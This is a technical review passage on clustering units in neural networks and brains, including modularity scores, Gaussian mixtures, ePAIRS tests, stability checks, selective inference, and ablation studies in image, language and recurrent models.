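Researchers usually fit a Gaussian mixture, the model of bell-shaped clouds from the retina study, using expectation-maximisation. This method starts with a guess at the clouds and calculates the probability that each unit belongs to each cloud. It then re-estimates each cloud from all the units, weighting each unit by its probability of belonging to that cloud, and repeats both steps.

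Suppose two equally common clouds are centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A unit at 2 has a 50% probability of belonging to either. A unit at 1.5 has an 88% probability of belonging to the cloud at 0, whereas k-means would assign it to that cloud without giving a probability. *Revisiting k-means* (2011) describes how the two algorithms are related. If all the clouds are round and equally wide, the probabilities become 0 or 1 as that width shrinks towards zero, and the mixture turns into k-means.

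Researchers often still use the probabilities to assign each item to a single cluster. *CONCOCT* (2013), a program that sorts fragments of DNA, assigns each fragment to its most probable cluster. It also tries a range of cluster counts and keeps the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, as Baden and colleagues did.

This criterion works well when the clusters are bell-shaped. *Turtle shell clustering* (2026) applies it to data drawn from four bell-shaped clouds, and of the numbers from two to nine, four scores best. However, *A probabilistic approach to emission-line galaxy classification* (2017) points out that a single cluster with a curved or lopsided shape may take two or more bells to describe. The criterion then gives the number of bells, which is higher than the number of clusters. An alternative, the integrated complete likelihood, adds a penalty when many points have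 uncertain membership, so it tends to give fewer clusters.

The result also depends on which cluster shapes the model allows. In the retina study, each cluster had 81 parameters because its cloud could be wider in some of the 40 dimensions than in others but could not tilt. A cloud that can tilt needs 860 parameters by *CONCOCT*'s formula, *D*(*D* + 3)/2 for *D* dimensions. Each extra cluster would then have to improve the fit far more to be worth adding.

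### Communities and the Q score

Community detection treats the units as points in a network, with a link between each pair whose strength is their similarity. The aim is to find groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. But simply minimising the links between groups doesn't work, because putting everything in one group leaves no links between groups at all. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, argues that a good division has fewer links between groups than chance would produce. The modularity score *Q* measures this:

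*Q* = Σ (*w* − *a*²), added up over the groups.

Here *w* is the share of all similarity that lies between members of the group, and *a* is the share that involves its members, counting similarity to outsiders at half weight. If similarity were spread at random, with each unit keeping its total, the expected value of *w* would be *a*².

For units A to D, the similarity matrix has 12 entries, excluding each unit's similarity to itself. Four entries are 0.9 and eight are 0.1, for a total of 4.4. With A and B in one group and C and D in the other, the within-group entries add up to 3.6, so their share of the total is 3.6/4.4 = 0.82. Each group accounts for half the similarity, so the expected share is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. This gives a *Q* of about 0.32, and all other groupings have a lower *Q*.

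| Grouping | Within-group share | Expected share | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B; C and D | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| A and B; C; D | 0.41 | 0.375 | 0.03 |
| All four together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A; B; C; D | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A and C; B and D | 0.09 | 0.50 | −0.41 |

A perfect split into two equal groups, with no similarity between them, has a *Q* of only 0.5. For *c* equal groups the maximum is 1 − 1/*c*, so a higher *Q* can reflect more groups.

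A real layer has too many possible groupings to try each one. Newman's algorithm is a shortcut that uses a matrix of each pair's actual similarity minus its expected similarity. The matrix's leading eigenvector contains one number per unit, and the algorithm splits the units by the sign of that number. For A to D the signs are +, +, −, −. The algorithm then tries to split each group in the same way and keeps a split only if it raises *Q*. If no split raises *Q*, all the units stay in one group.

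Newman tested the method on a record of friendships in a karate club that later split in two after a dispute. The two groups it found matched the real split exactly. The size of each member's number in the eigenvector, ignoring its sign, also indicates how clearly that member belongs to their group. The leaders of the two factions had the largest numbers, while a number near zero marks a borderline case.

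Maximising *Q* picks the number of groups automatically, but it can miss small groups even when they are unmistakable, as Fortunato and Barthélemy found in *Resolution limit in community detection*. The size below which this happens depends on the number of links in the whole network. Many researchers therefore multiply the expected share by a resolution parameter γ. For units A to D, the two pairs score highest at any γ between about 0.36 and 3.3. Below that range, a single group of all four units scores highest, and above it, four separate units do.

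Louvain, a popular algorithm for large networks, moves one point at a time to whichever group raises the score most. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that a point that holds a group together can move elsewhere, leaving behind a group whose parts have no links between them. In their tests, up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Their algorithm, Leiden, can split groups before it treats them as single points, and it guarantees that every group is connected. Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden at several resolutions to find groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

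### Units that fit two groups

A unit whose activation is *f* + *c*, the sum of a face signal and a car signal, belongs with both the face units and the car units. If the two signals are independent and equally strong, the unit's activation has a correlation of 0.71 with each. An algorithm that allows only one group per unit has to put it in one or the other. If it puts the unit with the face units, ablating the "face" cluster will also damage car recognition.

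The probabilities in a Gaussian mixture don't solve this. A 50% probability for each of two clusters means that the two are equally likely to have produced the unit, not that the unit does both jobs. Since the probabilities add up to 1, no unit can belong fully to two clusters. The formula for *Q* also allows fractional memberships that add up to 1. Lange and colleagues noticed cases where fractional memberships gave a higher *Q* than whole ones, but used only whole memberships in their experiments. Researchers who expect many mixed units can instead split them, as Bağcı and colleagues do, or cluster directions.

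### An experiment with eight similarity measures

Lange and colleagues tested whether the choice of similarity measure matters in practice. They trained small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They calculated eight measures: covariance, input gradients, output gradients and the Hessian, each with and without normalisation. For each measure they searched for the grouping with the highest *Q*. They began with Newman's method, then repeatedly picked a unit at random and reconsidered its group, sometimes accepting a slightly lower *Q* in the hope of finding a higher one later.

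The networks differed in their regularisation, the restrictions used in training to keep a network from memorising its examples. The team tested nine strengths of a penalty on the squares of the weights (L2), seven of a penalty on their absolute values (L1), and fourteen of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Nine runs of each setting gave 270 networks. The team discarded 21 that recognised fewer than 80% of the test digits, leaving 249. They also analysed 500 untrained networks with random weights for reference.

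They had expected dropout to lower *Q* by spreading each function over many units. Instead, it raised *Q* more than either penalty did, especially for upstream measures. The number of clusters hardly changed. *Q* rose because the units within a cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. For example, if the similarity within pairs of units A to D rises to 1 and that between pairs falls to 0, *Q* goes from 0.32 to 0.5, but the pairs stay the same. A higher *Q* therefore doesn't imply that a network divides its task into more parts, or more sensible ones.

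The number of clusters wasn't informative either. A layer rarely had more than six, and untrained networks had about as many, so Lange and colleagues attribute the number mainly to the images.

They had also expected the eight measures to give roughly the same groups. Instead, the measures mostly agreed within each of the two families but little between them. One possible explanation was that a layer has many different groupings with nearly the same *Q*, and each measure had happened to produce a different one. To check, the team calculated *Q* for one measure's best grouping using another measure's similarities, and found much the same pattern of agreement.

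Upstream measures agreed with each other only after training. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks with random weights, so that agreement can't be evidence that training had organised the units by function. It may be partly built into the formulas, since the Hessian in this type of network is calculated from the output gradients. Training brought upstream and downstream groups slightly closer together.

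The published version of the study adds networks with 256 units per layer and networks with five hidden layers. Dropout had a much weaker effect in the wide networks, but the upstream and downstream groups still differed in both the wide and the deep networks.

Units grouped by their responses therefore need not have similar effects on the output, and units that work together on the output may be spread across several response clusters. How often this happens in other networks is uncertain. The networks were small and all learned the same simple task, and it isn't obvious that recognising digits has separate parts for groups of units to specialise in. Lange and colleagues also compared groupings without ablating the clusters. They think similarity in response and similarity in effect may align better in larger models with more structured tasks.

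### Larger models

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) had already ablated response-based clusters in bigger image classifiers. They grouped units by the correlation of their activations, removed one cluster's members from one layer at a time, and compared the damage with the damage from removing each of 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. In VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, removing a cluster lowered accuracy roughly 13 to 26% more on average than removing a random set. In ResNet18, removing a cluster did unusually heavy damage more often than expected, but on average it did slightly less damage than removing a random set.

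In both networks, the damage varied less across image classes than it did for random sets. So some of the clusters mattered as groups, but they didn't specialise in recognising particular kinds of object.

In language models, the evidence comes mostly from sparse autoencoder features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from each layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. For each feature, they listed the 20 output tokens that its direction promotes most, then used the list to calculate two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on the list. The output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when they amplify the feature.

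Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero, and amplifying it moderately did not steer the text towards that word. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network, and output scores mainly in the last third. Grouping features by what triggers them would therefore reveal little about the effects of many features, particularly in late layers.

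*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports a similar gap in written descriptions of features. Descriptions based on a feature's effect on the output usually captured that effect better than descriptions based on the inputs that activate the feature most strongly.

An appendix to *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) directly compares grouping features by their effects with grouping them by their directions, though only for one hand-picked "wedding" feature in an early Gemma model. Features with similar effects included "bride and groom" and "ceremony", while those with similar directions included "parents" and "siblings". Both groups included "marriage" and "wife".

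One solution is to require similarity in both inputs and outputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activation, and by how much the neuron contributes to each likely next word. They often found neurons with similar inputs and opposite effects. They combine the input similarity *u* and the output similarity *v* using the harmonic mean, 2*uv*/(*u* + *v*), and count negative values as zero, so two neurons with opposite effects score 0. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5.

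A test of this method used 16 clusters and questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. With k-means on the two lists joined end to end, 14.4% of the pairs that shared a cluster had entirely opposite effects. With the harmonic mean and spectral clustering, which runs k-means on eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, only 0.1% did.

The ablation experiments used 64 clusters. Removing a single cluster usually had little effect, but for a few clusters it had specific effects that matched their labels. For example, the model normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. With a cluster labelled "capital city first token" removed, it answered "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Removing a "Dallas Texas" cluster instead lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

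Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes leads the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Zeroing a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, but it also made about a fifth of the answers incoherent.

Arora and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand (64, and 20 for the pills prompt), so the ablations don't establish that the model has either number of distinct groups. The 64 clusters also had an average silhouette score of only 0.19. This score compares how close a neuron is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. It ranges from −1 for a neuron in the wrong cluster, through 0 for a borderline case, to 1 for clear separation.

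## Testing whether the groups are real

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that a clustering algorithm returns groups even from a homogeneous population, and that the differences between those groups can look large. Suppose 100 units have one-number profiles spread evenly from 0 to 1. With *k* = 2, k-means splits them at 0.5 into groups that average about 0.25 and 0.75. A researcher could easily label these groups "weak" and "strong" responders, although the nearly identical units at 0.49 and 0.51 end up in different groups.

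Plotting the profiles isn't enough to show that the groups are real. A profile may have dozens of dimensions, so researchers often map the units in two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm that keeps each unit's nearest neighbours close to it. It preserves long distances much less faithfully, so a gap on the map may not correspond to a gap in the data. Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, give this as the reason why separate regions on their map of tumour samples don't prove that there are distinct subtypes.

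### PAIRS and ePAIRS

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, asked whether the rat's posterior parietal cortex contains specialised kinds of neuron or one general-purpose population. Their test, PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity), treats each neuron's response profile as an arrow from the origin. The arrow's direction depends on the pattern of responses and its length on their strength. If the neurons fall into groups, the arrows within each group point in nearly the same direction. The test has five steps.

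1. Use principal component analysis to reduce each unit's profile to a few numbers.
2. For each unit, find the *k* arrows closest to it in direction and average the angles to them.
3. Take the median of these averages over all the units, θ_data.
4. Draw the same number of arrows at random from a Gaussian, which is a single cloud with no groups, and measure their angles in the same way. Thousands of draws give a typical value, θ_random.
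5. Calculate the index, (θ_random − θ_data) / θ_random. The share of random draws with a median angle at least as small as the real one gives a *p*-value.

An index of 0 means the arrows are as close together as random ones. A positive index, which can be at most 1, means they are closer together, and a negative index means they are more evenly spread than random ones.

For example, 12 units with two-number profiles give 12 arrows that lie flat on a page. If the arrows were random and *k* were 1, the median angle to the nearest neighbour would be about 11°. If the real arrows form three bunches of four, with 5° between neighbours in a bunch, the index is (11 − 5)/11, or 0.55. If they point in 12 evenly spaced directions, neighbours are 30° apart and the index is −1.7.

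*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* applies this formula to 2,380 cells, with eight numbers per cell and 10,000 random draws. The index was between 0.67 and 0.70 for every *k* from 2 to 39, so the typical angle between neighbours was about a third of that in the random draws. *Laminar differences in decision-related neural activity in dorsal premotor cortex* describes a cruder check for data with only two numbers per cell, which counts the arrows in each of eight equal sectors and tests whether the counts differ more than expected by chance.

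A round Gaussian is often the wrong comparison, because profiles usually vary more in some dimensions than in others. If a single cloud is ten times as long as it is wide, half its arrows lie within 6° of the long axis, whereas in a round cloud half lie within 45° of any given axis. Neighbouring arrows are therefore closer together in the long cloud, and the index is positive even though there is only one group. *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ePAIRS, which corrects for this by giving the random cloud the same variance in each dimension as the data.

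Raposo and colleagues found no categories among parietal neurons. Task variables and response timing seemed to be distributed across them at random. But in *Categorical representations of decision-variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Hirokawa, Vaughan and Kepecs report distinct groups of neurons in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobe. These groups match variables in a model of the animal's choices, such as reward size and the animal's confidence.

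*Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* tests ePAIRS on artificial data drawn from either one Gaussian or several, and ePAIRS detected clustering only when there were several. For their recordings from a frontal area of the mouse brain, the team reduced each neuron's response over time to 26 numbers. The test's outcome was the same with as few as eight numbers and for every *k* from 1 to 10. They estimated that they needed at least 400 neurons to detect structure in what the neurons encoded, so a negative result from a small sample isn't very informative.

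### Prefrontal and parietal neurons in mice

In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) ran ePAIRS on neurons labelled only by region. They recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of six mice and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex of four. The mice heard two tones with a one-second delay between them, waited another second, and licked a spout if the tones matched. For each of the four possible pairs of high and low tones, the team averaged each neuron's firing over four periods (each tone and the later part of each delay), which gave each neuron a profile of 16 numbers.

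The test used *k* = 3 and a Gaussian with the same covariance as the profiles. In both regions, the angles differed from the Gaussian's (*p* < 0.001). Profiles built from activity before the first tone showed no such difference, which suggests that the structure is related to the task.

A Gaussian mixture model then divided the prefrontal neurons into four clusters and the parietal neurons into three. One prefrontal cluster distinguished high from low tones while the tones played. Another was active during the delays and carried first the identity of the tone, then the decision whether to lick.

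Osako and colleagues used light to switch off each whole region in the mice, which made them less accurate, but silenced individual clusters only in a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another. They had trained this network to do the task and to reproduce the recorded activity of the two prefrontal clusters. Silencing the tone units impaired the network's performance during the tones but not during the delays, and silencing the memory units did the reverse. This is evidence that clusters like these can divide up the work this way, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in the mouse, because the researchers built the two response patterns into the network.

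### Why a rejected null is not enough

When ePAIRS rejects the null, the profiles don't look like a single Gaussian cloud, but groups are only one possible reason. Suppose 100 units each prefer a different direction of motion φ, evenly spaced around the circle, and each unit has the profile (cos φ, sin φ, cos 2φ, sin 2φ). These units don't form groups, because no gap separates some profiles from the rest.

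All 100 profiles lie along one closed curve, and each is 5.7° from its neighbours. Arrows drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance spread through all four dimensions, and their median nearest neighbour is about 18.5° away. The index is therefore 0.69, about the same as for the 2,380 orbitofrontal cells. Those cells may well form real groups, but the index alone can't distinguish groups from a smooth curve.

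Fitting a Gaussian mixture afterwards doesn't help much, because the Bayesian information criterion may favor several Gaussians even when the data form a single ring. The four prefrontal clusters that Osako and colleagues found could be four distinct types or four parts of a continuum. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* likewise leaves open whether the neurons fall into discrete clusters, even though most matched one of a repeatable set of response patterns.

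PAIRS and ePAIRS can also miss real groups that differ only in the strength of their responses, because both tests measure only angles.

It isn't clear why Raposo and colleagues found no categories in the parietal cortex of rats while Osako and colleagues found them in mice. Osako and colleagues suggest that the task matters. In their task, the same first tone can lead to either response, depending on the second tone, which might lead neurons to specialise. They also acknowledge that recent work has found no modules in most brain areas.

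### Stability checks

If the groups are real, they should survive changes to the analysis that have nothing to do with the units. To measure this, researchers cluster twice and compare the results, usually with the adjusted Rand index. This index considers every pair of units and counts the pairs that share a cluster in both groupings. It then corrects for the number expected by chance:

ARI = (*n* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

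Here *n* is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both groupings, *E* is the number expected by chance, and *M* is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first grouping and the number that do in the second.

Suppose one run divides six units into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Of the 15 pairs of units, six share a cluster in the first run, seven in the second and four in both. *E* is therefore 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 and *M* is 6.5, so the index is 1.2/3.7, or 0.32. This is lower than the proportion of pairs on which the runs agree, 10/15 or 0.67, because much of that agreement would occur by chance.

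The easiest check is to rerun the algorithm on the same profiles from a new random starting point, or seed. Groups can fail even this check. When Nellen and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to one fixed set of profiles from the mouse visual cortex, the result depended heavily on the seed, and more so as they increased the number of clusters.

A harder check is to cluster the same units with a different algorithm. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* found 94 clusters by looking for dense regions on a t-SNE map, then clustered the same neurons with a version of Louvain. By its criterion, 59 of the 94 were reproducible. The rest tended to be small and together contained about a quarter of the neurons.

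Researchers can also change the data. With real neurons, they can compare each neuron's profiles from two halves of the trials. The same team discarded 3,970 of 20,046 neurons because their two profiles had a correlation below 0.5. A trained artificial network normally gives the same activation for the same input, so repeating trials would be pointless. Researchers can instead cluster its units twice, with a different set of inputs each time. If the two groupings disagree, the clusters depend on the choice of inputs.

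Retraining a network from a new seed is a more demanding test. Units in the two networks don't correspond one to one, so researchers can't calculate the adjusted Rand index, but they can still check whether clusters with similar average profiles appear in both. The frontal cortex study faced the same problem with two sets of recordings. The second set produced 86 clusters, and the team could easily match 48 of them to clusters from the first. They chose the matches by correlation and partly by eye, and with so many clusters to choose from, some good matches would probably have appeared by chance.

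Untrained networks, like the 500 that Lange and colleagues analysed, provide a control. If a network with random weights produces the same clusters, training can't explain them.

Even perfect stability doesn't prove that there are separate types. In the row of 100 evenly spread units, k-means with *k* = 2 cuts close to 0.5 every time, so the adjusted Rand index is close to 1. For this reason, Bi and colleagues treat stability as evidence that a result is reproducible, not that the population consists of separate types. Varying the number of clusters is more informative. If there are seven types, agreement between runs should be highest at seven, because with any other number the algorithm has to split or merge some types, and it may do so differently each time.

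### Using the same data twice

After clustering, researchers often test whether the clusters differ. An ordinary significance test is invalid here if it uses the same data that produced the clusters. Statisticians call this mistake double dipping. For example, if you split 100 values from a single bell curve into a lower and an upper half, the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. A *t*-test gives a value of about 13, where 2 is usually enough to claim a difference, even though the split created the difference and all the values come from one group.

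Holding back some samples for testing is awkward because clusters found in one set don't automatically define clusters in the other. Bi and colleagues describe an alternative for count data called count splitting, which randomly divides every count into two nearly independent parts, one for finding the clusters and one for testing them. This works if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, but real counts often vary more than that.

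Neither method helps if researchers look at the clusters first and then choose which comparison to test. Bi and colleagues note that the resulting bias can remain even when the final test uses an independent sample.

Selective inference uses all the data and compares the result with a different distribution. Let *T* be the difference between two clusters' averages on one feature. The method shifts the data to vary *T*, repeats the clustering for each value, and records which values give the same clusters. It then compares the observed *T* with a normal distribution restricted to those values. In the bell-curve example, only large differences would reproduce the same two halves, and 1.6 is not unusual among them.

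Mizui and colleagues extended selective inference to data that a neural network has compressed before k-means groups them. They tested it on simulated data with no groups, using 100 to 500 samples, 250 to 1,000 features, and 10,000 trials per setting. At a significance level of 5%, the ordinary test's false-positive rate was above 5% in every setting, while the rate for selective inference stayed below 5%. A simpler correction, which multiplies the *p*-value by the number of possible groupings, also kept the rate below 5%. But for 200 samples and three clusters that number is 3²⁰⁰, which has 96 digits, so the correction rarely detects real differences.

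They then tried the method on immune cells, dividing 1,500 cells into three clusters and testing 1,000 genes for differences between each pair of clusters. One run used only memory T cells, and the other used three known cell types.

| Cells | Pair of clusters | Significant genes, ordinary test | Significant genes, selective inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 0 and 1 | 507 | 34 |
| One type | 0 and 2 | 426 | 99 |
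| One type | 1 and 2 | 717 | 78 |
| Three types | 0 and 1 | 668 | 639 |
| Three types | 0 and 2 | 452 | 279 |
| Three types | 1 and 2 | 732 | 699 |

The ordinary test finds hundreds of differences whether or not the cells belong to different types. The correction removes most of the differences within one type and keeps most of those between types. At a 5% level, chance would produce about 50 significant genes in 1,000, and the corrected counts for one type are not far from that. The true number of genes that differ within the type is unknown, since memory T cells may differ among themselves in other ways.

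The method assumes that the noise is Gaussian with a known covariance and that the compressing network was trained on other data. In further simulations, Mizui and colleagues found that error rates stayed near 5% when they estimated the variance, but occasionally exceeded 5% when the noise wasn't Gaussian.

Another approach is to generate synthetic data that resemble the real data but contain only one group. Researchers run their whole analysis on the synthetic data, including clustering, and see how many differences between groups it reports. Bi and colleagues illustrate this with a program called ClusterDE. The approach suits procedures with many steps, where selective inference would be hard to work out. However, the synthetic data have to reproduce whatever might create false groups in the real data. The Gaussian in ePAIRS is a one-group null of this kind, and it fails in the ring example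 because it doesn't reproduce the curve.

Even a valid test of this sort can show that two clusters of units have different averages without showing that they are separate groups. The two halves of an evenly spread row have different averages, and a good test should detect the difference. Bi and colleagues likewise note that a valid comparison between two selected clusters doesn't establish that each cluster is a population of its own.

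### DECEMber, a test for types in the visual system

Earlier models of the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) had produced profiles with no clear clusters. Either V1 has no discrete functional types, or the models failed to show them. Nellen and colleagues tried to find out which by training a model to favor clusters and checking whether the neurons fit them. They call the method DECEMber, for deep embedding clustering via expectation maximization-based refinement.

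The starting point is the usual response-predicting network, with each neuron's weights *z* as its profile. Nellen and colleagues first train this network normally for a while, so that the profiles already carry some information. They then run k-means on the profiles to get initial centres for a chosen number of clusters, and continue training with a new objective:

*L* = *L*_model + β *L*_cluster

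*L*_model measures how badly the network predicts the responses, *L*_cluster measures how poorly the profiles fit into clusters, and β sets the weight of *L*_cluster.

The method first calculates the probability *q*ᵢⱼ that neuron *i* belongs to cluster *j*. It then computes a sharper target *p*ᵢⱼ by squaring each probability, dividing by the cluster's total membership so that big clusters don't dominate, and rescaling so that each neuron's targets add up to 1. A neuron with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two equally large clusters gets targets of 0.94 and 0.06. The loss *L*_cluster is Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ/*q*ᵢⱼ), which is zero when the probabilities equal their targets, so training pulls each neuron towards the cluster it fits best.

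After each batch of data, the method re-estimates the centre and width of every cluster by expectation-maximisation. It models each cluster with a *t*-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a few outlying neurons have less influence on the estimates.

DECEMber's adjustable widths turned out to be essential. An earlier method, deep embedding clustering, gives every cluster the same fixed width. When Nellen and colleagues tried it on their simulated neurons, 2,000 in one group and 500 in the other, the two cluster centres soon collapsed into one. If the centres coincide, every neuron is equally likely to belong to each cluster and the targets are equal too, so the loss is zero even though the result is useless. DECEMber put all 2,500 neurons in the right group.

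If neuron types exist, the extra clustering term should make separately trained models agree more about which neurons belong together, without making their predictions worse. Agreement should also peak when the number of clusters matches the true number of types. If types don't exist, a strong clustering term has to erase real differences between neurons, which should make the predictions worse.

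Nellen and colleagues first tried DECEMber on marmoset retinas, where discrete cell types are well established. One retina had 145 labelled cells of four types, with 78, 40, 22 and 5 cells. Across three seeds, DECEMber's groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.96, higher than k-means or a Gaussian mixture, and they matched the labels almost perfectly. The model's predictions correlated with the cells' responses at 0.81. A second retina had 73 labelled cells of two types, and all three methods sorted them perfectly.

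This is a good result, but the labels came from running k-means on other measurements of the same cells' activity. The agreement is therefore between two groupings by response, without separate evidence from the shape of these particular cells.

The V1 test used 54,569 neurons from seven mice that had viewed natural images. It tried from 5 to 60 clusters in steps of five, because estimates of the number of neuron types range from 20 to 50. The adjusted Rand index was about twice that of Gaussian mixtures fitted to an ordinary model, so the profiles have some repeatable structure. But the index had no clear peak at any number of clusters. Training for longer or shorter before adding the clustering term changed how consistent the groups were but didn't produce a peak.

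Raising β above 10,000 made the model worse at predicting the neurons' responses without making the groups more consistent, as expected if the neurons formed a continuum. But the clusters looked increasingly separate on the t-SNE maps, so choosing a model by its map would have favored the ones that had erased the most real variation.

Nellen and colleagues conclude that these excitatory V1 neurons probably don't fall into discrete functional types, and that their responses form a continuum with some local structure. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues had described mouse V1 in much the same way.

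One objection is that the model in this experiment doesn't account for rotation, so a real type could appear as a continuum of orientations. An earlier model that did account for rotation partly answers this objection. Its groupings were about as consistent as DECEMber's, but still not consistent enough to support a claim of distinct types.

A more serious gap is that no positive control shows agreement peaking at the right number of clusters. In the marmoset retina, the researchers gave the method the right number, four, so that experiment doesn't show whether agreement would have peaked there. The missing peak in V1 is therefore only suggestive.

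The team also tested two data sets without reliable labels. In the mouse retina, DECEMber made the groupings more consistent, with smaller gains where there were fewer neurons. For 1,000 neurons from macaque V4, a later visual area, it doubled the consistency without noticeably worsening the predictions. The V4 clusters didn't fully match 12 groups that earlier researchers had proposed, but nobody had verified those groups by an independent method.

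For V1, the best support comes from studies of the neurons' shapes and electrical properties, which have also found no clear boundaries between types. Nellen and colleagues recommend that future attempts to define V1 types combine responses with shape and genetic data, as researchers have done in the retina.

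## Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

In a recurrent network, the units feed back into one another, so activity can persist or change after the input ends. Neuroscientists train such networks on the tasks they give to animals and use them as rough models of the prefrontal cortex. Because they design the tasks, they know which ones share a step, such as remembering a direction, and can check whether the clusters of units match those steps.

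### Twenty tasks and 256 units

In 2019, a team based mainly at New York University trained a single network of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks. The stimuli are directions around a circle, presented in one or both of two modalities, which stand for kinds of information such as motion and colour. The network responds by indicating a direction. Another 20 inputs, one per task, specify which rule applies.

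| Family | Tasks | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | Respond in the direction of the stimulus |
| Anti | 3 | Respond in the opposite direction |
| Decision | 5 | Choose the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli |
| Delayed decision | 5 | Choose the stronger of two stimuli separated by a delay |
| Matching | 4 | Respond or hold still, depending on whether two successive stimuli match |

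The 256 units had only one label, "recurrent unit". To profile them, the team used task variance, which measures how much a unit's response depends on the stimulus during one task:

TVᵢ(*A*) = ⟨(*r*ᵢ(*j*, *t*) − *r̄*ᵢ(*t*))²⟩

Here *r*ᵢ(*j*, *t*) is the activity of unit *i* at time *t* when the network performs task *A* with stimulus *j*, *r̄*ᵢ(*t*) is its average over all stimuli at time *t*, and the angle brackets mean an average over stimuli and times. For this measurement, the team switched off the network's internal noise and left out the period before the first stimulus.

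Suppose a unit responds to four stimuli with 1, 0, 0 and 0 throughout a task. Its average response is 0.25 and its task variance is 0.19. A unit that responds equally to all four, for example at 0.5, has a task variance of zero no matter how active it is.

Each unit's profile is a list of its variances in 20 tasks, each divided by the largest. The team dropped units with almost no variance in any task and ran k-means on the rest, choosing the number of clusters between 2 and 30 that gave the best silhouette score. They report about 15 clusters in the text, but the plot of the example network has only 12 numbered clusters. Units in the same cluster mostly varied in the same subset of tasks.

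The team then removed the clusters one at a time, by setting their units' outgoing weights to zero, and measured performance on all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialised for the Anti tasks, and two others for decisions about stimuli in modality 1 and modality 2 respectively. A fourth had high variance in both immediate and delayed decisions, which suggests that the network uses some of the same units for both. The recurrent units therefore formed several functional groups, most of which corresponded to steps that several tasks share, not to single tasks. Networks trained from other starting points gave similar results.

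### Comparing two tasks

To compare a unit's role in two tasks, the team defined its fractional task variance:

FTVᵢ(*A*, *B*) = (TVᵢ(*A*) − TVᵢ(*B*)) / (TVᵢ(*A*) + TVᵢ(*B*))

A unit with a task variance of 0.09 in task *A* and 0.01 in task *B* scores (0.09 − 0.01)/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.8. A score of 1 means the unit varies only in task *A*, −1 means it varies only in task *B*, and 0 means it varies equally in both. The 20 tasks form 190 pairs, and the team described five typical distributions of scores across all the units.

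| Pair of tasks | Scores across the units | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and Anti | Peaks near 1 and −1 | Separate units for each task |
| Delayed and immediate decision | Skewed towards the delayed task | All units for the immediate task also serve the delayed one |
| Decision with one modality, and with a second to ignore | One broad hump around 0 | Overlapping units |
| Decisions that ignore modality 2, and that ignore modality 1 | Peaks near 1, −1 and 0 | A private group for each task and a shared group |
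| Respond to matching categories, and to non-matching ones | Peaks at the ends with a spread between | Many private units, with the rest mixed |

The fourth pair provides the clearest causal evidence. In these two context-dependent tasks, both modalities are present and the rule determines which one is relevant. Removing either task's private group made the network fail that task but left the other decision tasks intact, which is a double dissociation. Removing the shared group impaired performance on all the decision tasks.

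The weights explain how the groups work. Modality 1 has strong connections to the first private group but not to the second. The two private groups inhibit each other, and both excite the shared group, which makes the decision. The rule input for the second task also inhibits the first private group, so that group goes silent when the network should ignore modality 1.

As a check, the team multiplied the activities by a random rotation matrix, which mixes the units but preserves the geometry of the population's activity. The distributions of fractional task variance clearly changed, so the pattern depends on how individual units behave.

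### What task variance leaves out

A unit whose responses to up, right, down and left are 1, 0, 0, 0 responds only to up, and a unit with responses of 0, 0, 1, 0 responds only to down. Both have a task variance of 0.19, as does a unit with responses of 0, 1, 1, 1, which is active for every direction except up. If their responses follow the same pattern in every task, all three will end up in the same cluster. "Anti unit" is therefore still an aggregate label for units that can have quite different incoming and outgoing weights.

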